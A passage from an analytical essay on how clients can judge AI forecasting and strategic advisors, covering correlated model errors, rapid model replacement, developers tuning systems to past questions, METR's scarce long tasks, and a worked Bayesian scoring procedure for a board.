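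Spiro's data on the direction of the errors are more convincing. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Bosse and colleagues saw the same tendency in five newer combinations of models, whose average forecasts ranged from 37 to 42 percent on questions where 29 percent of the answers were "yes".

In the venture tournament, most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects very similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between their rankings. Combining all the models did no better than using the best one alone. Combining the two best models from different companies raised the correlation with the actual ranking from 0.74, for the best single model, to 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant.

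Shared errors make agreement between models poor evidence that they are right. These errors matter less when the client compares two models, because a mistake both make cancels in the difference between their scores. But the client learns only which model is better from this comparison, and both may be worse than a simple base rate.

### Models replaced before the results arrive

Models that reach the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, stay there for a median of about seven weeks (Epoch AI, 2026). At that rate, about 37 models would hold first place during the five years a strategic decision may take to resolve. Even on ForecastBench, a system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, slightly longer than a model typically leads the index.

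A client can keep using an old model, but its maker may withdraw it, and a newer one may be much better. Even if the model stays the same, a new prompt, search tool or data source can affect the quality of advice. Metaculus lets developers improve their bots during a tournament, so a bot's final score may combine the results of several systems.

The old record remains useful if skill carries over from one version to the next. The client can treat versions like different kinds of decision and discount the old results in the same way. If the shrinkage constant k is 100 and the correlation in skill between successive versions is 0.8, then 1,000 resolved forecasts from the previous version are worth about 139 from the new one. Taken alone, 1,000 from the version before that would be worth about 59.

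Newer versions also tend to be better, so the client should add the average improvement to the starting estimate. But a model that is better overall isn't necessarily better at the client's task. In the venture tournament, a small version of Google's Gemma model beat a much larger one, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom despite good results on most common benchmarks.

A client can also connect versions by storing everything a model could read when it gave its advice, then giving the same case to a new model later. The new model's training data must end before the outcome became known, so if a case took five years to resolve, the client could use it only with models that were already out of date.

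### Systems tuned to the test

An AI developer can try hundreds of versions of a system on old questions and enter the one that scores best. Hindustan Times describes how start-ups give their bots snapshots of past data and rerun them on the same questions as often as they like. This may improve a system, but it also selects for luck.

In the prompt study, the best of 37 alternative prompts improved the average Brier score by 0.014, and the standard error for one prompt was about 0.0055. If all the prompts had been equally good and their luck independent, the best would still have appeared to improve the score by about 0.012 by chance. Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for the number of prompts and didn't claim that the best one was better, but a developer who reported only that prompt would have claimed an edge for it.

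Some organisers have begun to guard against lucky results. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, a survey of bots in a Metaculus tournament, used only the 42 bots with at least 100 scored questions to find which features were associated with good results. It also controlled the false discovery rate. This reduces the risk that a feature appears to matter by chance, but luck may still have inflated the top bot's score, since that bot was singled out for scoring highest.

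Clients can best protect themselves by freezing the system before scoring it on new questions. If the developer changes the system during the test, the client should treat it as a new version. The client also shouldn't publish the exact mix of questions in advance, because strategies that require no knowledge can earn good scores on a known test.

### The longest tasks are the scarcest

Even a well-funded organisation has trouble finding enough long tasks. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

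Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. If a model completes three of the five, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent. METR can use results on shorter tasks to narrow the estimate, but this assumes that the relation between task length and success also holds at lengths where it has few tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

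Running the model again on the same five tasks wouldn't solve this, because the client would still learn little about other long tasks. METR can commission new tasks and grade them soon after the model finishes, but a client testing advice on mergers or wars can't create more cases and has to wait years for each result.

### A scoring procedure

A client can address most of these problems by setting up the record before asking for any advice:

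1. Register each recommendation before the outcome is known, with probabilities, deadlines and rules for grading. Log the model's version, prompt, tools and evidence.
2. Give every advisor the same cases and information, and record a simple benchmark such as a base rate or market price. If a model runs several times on a case, combine the runs into one forecast.
3. Group cases that depend on the same shock or belief before seeing any results, and allow for the correlation within each group.
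4. Use results from earlier versions to form a starting estimate for the current one, with a discount that reflects how much has changed.
5. Report a posterior range for the advisor's edge, which is the range of values that remain plausible after combining the starting estimate with the record. Show how it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

Suppose a board compares an AI advisor with its own committee. Over a year, both make four short-term forecasts about each of 30 decisions, and their probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points. The AI's Brier score is better by 0.04 on average. If the differences in score have a correlation of 0.2 within each decision and are independent between decisions, the 120 forecasts provide as much information as 75 independent ones. The standard error of the average difference due to luck is then at most 0.2/√75, or 0.023.

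If the edges of comparable AI systems over such committees average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then without any earlier record the board would shrink its estimate from the observed 0.04 to 0.017, with a 95 percent range from −0.013 to 0.047. The AI would have about an 87 percent chance of being better than the committee.

Now suppose the previous version had an edge of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, and skill in the two versions has a correlation of 0.8. The board can then

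- shrink the old record by its weight of 0.8, which gives 0.024;
- multiply by the correlation, which gives a starting estimate of 0.019 for the new version;
- combine this with the new record, which gets a weight of 0.27.

The estimate becomes 0.025, with a range of 0.001 to 0.048, and the chance that the AI is better rises to about 98 percent. Much of that confidence comes from the earlier version. If the correlation between versions were only 0.4, the estimate would be 0.022 and the chance would be about 93 percent. The board should report both results, since it can't measure the correlation from two versions.

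### From forecasts to strategic advice

This procedure can show fairly quickly whether an AI is good at predicting the facts that a strategy depends on. If the committee's probabilities were 20 points off on even bets and the AI knew the true ones, a board without an earlier record would need about 155 independent forecasts for the usual test. With four forecasts per decision, that means about 62 decisions. The board can also test the AI against market prices on public questions about related subjects, although a busy committee is unlikely to answer hundreds of them for comparison.

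It is much harder to learn whether the AI gives good strategic advice. Even an unlimited record of forecasts provides only as much evidence as about 33 strategic decisions, if k is 100 and the correlation between forecasting skill and strategic skill is 0.5. Nobody has measured that correlation for AI. Evidence from human advisors may not apply, because a person who forecasts well usually also understands what the organisation can carry out, and an AI may not. Testing many models wouldn't settle the question quickly either, because versions from the same company are too similar to provide many independent comparisons.

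Strategic advice also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how much market share a company would gain if it bought a rival. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

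The board will see results only for the options it chooses, and even accurate forecasts of those results don't show that the choices caused them. For example, if a company buys rivals only when its market is already growing, an advisor could correctly predict growth after each purchase without knowing whether the purchases helped.

For small, repeated decisions, the client can sometimes choose at random between two options that look about equally good, then compare the results with the AI's forecasts for each. This tests whether the AI understands the effects of the choice. A retailer could do this with prices in hundreds of shops. A board considering a merger makes that decision only once, so it would have to rely mainly on the AI's record with related forecasts and on its own judgement of the AI's reasoning.
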